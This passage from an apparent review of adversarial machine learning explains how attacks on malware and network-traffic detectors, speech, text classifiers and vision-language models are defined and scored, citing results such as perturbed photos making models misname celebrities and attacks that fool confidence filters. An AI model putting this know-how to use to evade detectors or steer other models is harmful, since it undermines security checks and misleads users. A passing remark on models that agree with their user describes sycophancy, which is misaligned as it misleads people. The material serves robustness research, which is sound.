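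Lists of "real-world" attacks also need careful reading. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews cases from ATLAS, the research organisation MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. One reason it gives for discounting a case is that academics carried out the attack without malice, so it is unclear who would have a real motive for it. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) classifies at least six cases from the AI Incident Database as traditional attacks and at least three as adversarial, two of them untargeted and one targeted. The attackers in the cases labelled "adversarial" did not necessarily use gradients or keep their changes small.

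More recent work has not filled the gap. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) says there is no concrete evidence that real attempts to evade intrusion detectors use gradients, but it relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for this claim. A lack of reports is also weak evidence that such attacks don't happen, since a victim may never notice a successful attack that makes an invisible change.

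A system also isn't safe just because its attackers avoid gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that attackers could run a similar search with random changes. People fooled "Not Hotdog", a phone app that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog, by posting pictures of objects such as a traffic cone.

### Software and network traffic

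A malicious program has to keep working after the change, and the distance between the two files is a poor guide to whether it does. A program of a million bytes behaves exactly as before if someone adds 100,000 bytes that it never reads, but one wrong byte in an instruction can make it crash. The natural set of similar inputs is therefore

$$N(x) = \{\, x' : x' \text{ does what the attacker needs } x \text{ to do} \,\}.$$

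No algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave the same way. Researchers therefore use changes that they know preserve the program's behavior, or run the altered program and watch what it does.

Many malware detectors turn a file into a list of features instead of reading its bytes directly. For example, the list may have a 1 or a 0 for each system function that the program may call. An attacker can use gradients to choose new values for these features, but *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022), a study of Windows malware, stresses that the result counts only if someone can build a real file with those values.

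An ε-ball around the features can therefore be both too large and too small. An ℓ0 ball of radius 10 allows an attacker to switch off any ten features, including functions the program needs to work. The same ball excludes a complete rewrite that changes 500 features and does the same damage. Gilmer and colleagues criticise two published defences for limiting the attacker to a small ℓ0 change, since malware authors already disguise their programs far more thoroughly.

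The features in a record of network traffic also depend on one another. If a connection sends ten packets with a total of 5,000 bytes, the average packet has 500 bytes. A ball around these three numbers includes points that no real connection can produce, such as the one with an average of 550 and the other two numbers unchanged. Robust accuracy in the ball may therefore count errors on traffic that cannot exist.

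An attack that works well on images may be a weak test of a malware detector. Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, split well-known attacks into components and recombined these into 576 attacks, 568 of them new. They tested the attacks on seven datasets under three kinds of norm. Which attacks did best depended heavily on the type of data, the norm and whether the model had adversarial training.

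For a malware detector that outputs only "malicious" or "benign", untargeted and targeted attacks are the same because there is only one wrong label. If the detector also names the malware family, there are many wrong labels, but the attacker still wants "benign", so the attack is targeted.

### Sound and text

A computer stores sound as a list of numbers that trace the movement of the air, so an attacker can make small changes to those numbers, as with pixels. Gilmer and colleagues mention an attack on speech recognition in which the altered recording was 99% similar to the original. That percentage is not enough to tell whether a listener would notice the change. If the change's peak is 1% of the recording's peak, it is 40 decibels quieter than the recording's peak. Loud music may hide a change that quiet, but nothing hides it during a silent pause.

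Harmless changes can also be very large. A tone of 500 vibrations per second repeats every two milliseconds. If we delay it by one millisecond, each peak lands where a trough was, and the difference between the two recordings reaches twice the peak height of the original wave. The tone still sounds the same, just as the shifted stripes looked the same.

Text has no equivalent of a slightly brighter pixel, because no values lie between one word and another. One substitute for the ball is a limit on how many words or characters an attacker inserts, deletes or replaces. Inserting one word into "The tablets are safe for children" gives "The tablets are not safe for children", which means the opposite. "Children can take these tablets safely" keeps the original meaning but takes six word edits. Any edit limit that allows this paraphrase also allows the reversal. If a classifier still labels the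 sentence with "not" as a claim of safety, it has made the same kind of mistake as the MNIST models whose predictions stayed the same after the digit changed.

Another approach lets the attacker replace words only with entries from a list of synonyms. This rules out inserting "not", but synonyms depend on context. "Solid" can replace "hard" in a sentence about ground, but not in "The exam was hard". The number of possible texts also grows quickly with the number of replacements allowed. If each word in a 20-word sentence has ten synonyms, there are 19,201 versions with at most two replacements, and about 7 × 10²⁰ with any number. A program can test all 19,201 versions but not all 7 × 10²⁰, and it cannot change words in small steps as PGD changes pixels.

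A third approach limits the distance between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a trained model assigns to words or sentences. This distance is continuous, but most points between two embeddings match no text. Words that appear in similar contexts often have similar embeddings, and these words can be opposites, such as "safe" and "dangerous". Like LPIPS, the measure relies on a trained network, so the network's mistakes can affect it.

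Since none of these limits guarantees that the meaning stays the same, people have to check the results, and this can change a score considerably. If an attack changes a classifier's label on 80 of 100 reviews, but readers find that 30 of those 80 now express a different opinion, at most 50 are sensitivity examples. Readers would also have to check the other 20 reviews, whose label did not change, because some may be invariance examples.

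Prompts meant to draw forbidden answers out of a language model have no similarity constraint, because the attacker can write them from scratch.

### Models that answer in words

A vision-language model takes a picture and a question and answers in words. It has no fixed list of labels, so "a cat", "a tabby" and "a pet on a sofa" may all be correct. An attack still succeeds when the output falls in a set S, but researchers now have to decide which phrases and sentences belong in S.

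The strictest targeted goal is an exact answer. A language model builds its answer from tokens, which are words or parts of words, and picks each one in the light of those before it. *Attention Hijacking* (2026) defines the attack as a search inside an ε-ball for the picture that minimises a loss between the model's output and a chosen sequence of tokens Y₁ … Y_m. With cross-entropy, for a question q, the problem is

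$$\min_{x'} \; -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log P(Y_i \mid x', q, Y_1, \ldots, Y_{i-1}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x'-x\|_p < \varepsilon.$$

If the model always picks the most likely token, it outputs exactly Y when every chosen token has the highest logit at its position:

$$\min_i \Big[ z_{Y_i} - \max_{k \neq Y_i} z_k \Big] > 0.$$

This is the condition for a targeted attack on a classifier, repeated m times. If any one of the m conditions fails, the model doesn't produce the exact answer. If the model instead picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, a ten-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 90% appears in full only about 35% of the time. *Attention Hijacking* also requires the same answer when the picture comes with other questions, which adds another set of conditions for each question.

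Most studies accept any answer with the right meaning. Zhang and colleagues altered photographs of ten celebrities to make models mistake each person for each of the other nine, which gave 90 pictures within an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. They computed the changes on public image models and tested them on commercial and open models that were current in spring 2026. An attack counted as a targeted success if the model named the chosen person, and as an untargeted success if it failed to name the real one.

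| Model | Targeted success | Untargeted success | Share of untargeted successes that named the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.2 | 54.4% | 95.6% | 57% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 48.9% | 87.8% | 56% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35.6% | 95.6% | 37% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.2% | 84.4% | 26% |

As with ordinary classifiers, making the models name a chosen person was much harder than stopping them from naming the real one. But when they failed to name the right person, they named the target far more often than the 11% expected from a random choice among the other nine. The untargeted success rate can include answers such as "I don't know", which hide a person's identity but do not give a false one. Zhang and colleagues left out GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 because these models refuse to identify people in pictures, and a refusal would look like a successful attack.

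An attacker's goal can also be broader than one exact answer but narrower than any error. In another test, Zhang and colleagues altered eight photographs of well-known historical events and counted an answer as a success if it called the event fake. They asked six models about each picture five times, and another language model sorted the answers. The success rate ranged from 37.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 100% for Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview.

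This kind of attack makes the model respond as if it saw another picture. However large ε is, the attack can produce only answers that would be honest responses to some picture. Zhang and colleagues give the example of asking "Who died today?" If the model can check the news, no picture will make it name a living celebrity.

The wording of the question also affects the score. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026) tests altered pictures and videos at ε of 4/255 or less and asks the model four separate questions about each. Depending on the question, the model passes if it names the target object as the main one, describes it in a sentence, or answers "yes" when asked whether it is there. A language model judges the answers. The yes-or-no question is the weakest evidence, because a model that tends to agree with its user may say "yes" to an unaltered picture too.

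*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when the attacker has the model's image encoder, targeted attacks for chosen captions succeed at rates near 100% on LLaVA, an open model, with its original encoder. An encoder trained to resist attacks helped at small radii, but most attacks still succeeded at 8/255. The paper's own defences were more robust.

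Other models are harder to steer. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) paired pictures with random targets, most of them unrelated to the picture, and found that success rates differed widely between models. Success on Granite-Vision-3.2-2B exceeded 45% at the larger radii. In one example, a perturbation with an ε of 0.05 changed the answer from "a military tank" to "an ambulance". The paper calls the altered picture visually indistinguishable from the original, but the tests on face photographs make that doubtful at this radius.

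Success rates for untargeted and targeted attacks are hard to compare across experiments. *DarkLLM* (2026) reports untargeted success of about 19% for its own attack on image captions, and between 34% and 66% for an earlier targeted attack on commercial models. This does not mean that forcing a chosen caption is easier than causing an error, because the attacks, models and tests of success all differ. A yes-or-no success rate also does not show how closely a caption matches the target. The paper scores that similarity separately, and the earlier attack's averages were only 0.16 to 0.31.

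Some tasks have a more exact test of whether an attack succeeded. *Pay Less Attention to Function Words for Free Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2025) covers models that find pictures matching a text and models that draw a box around a named object. In the search task, a targeted attack succeeds if the altered picture ranks first, or in the top five, for the chosen text. In the box task, the overlap between the model's box and the box the attacker chose must exceed half of the total area they cover. For two boxes 10 units square, the attack succeeds if one is 3 units to the side of the other (an overlap of 70 out of 130, or 54%) but fails at 4 units (60 out of 140, or 43%). For untargeted attacks, the paper measures how far the model's accuracy falls.

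An attack can also change only how confident the model appears. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* requires every character of the answer to stay the same and limits the perturbation to an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. This extends the goal that Papernot and colleagues called confidence reduction in 2015. The attacker lowers confidence in right answers and raises it in wrong ones, to mislead a system that accepts only high-confidence answers.

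On unaltered pictures, a typical confidence measure ranked a right answer above a wrong one 72% to 83% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. This fell to 9% or less under attack by someone who knew which answers were right. An attacker without that knowledge could still push the two measures tested this way down to between 26% and 46%, where 50% would be chance. In one test, a filter that normally accepted 10% of wrong answers was made to accept up to 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. These attacks never change the model's answer, so neither f(x′) ≠ y nor f(x′) = t would detect them.
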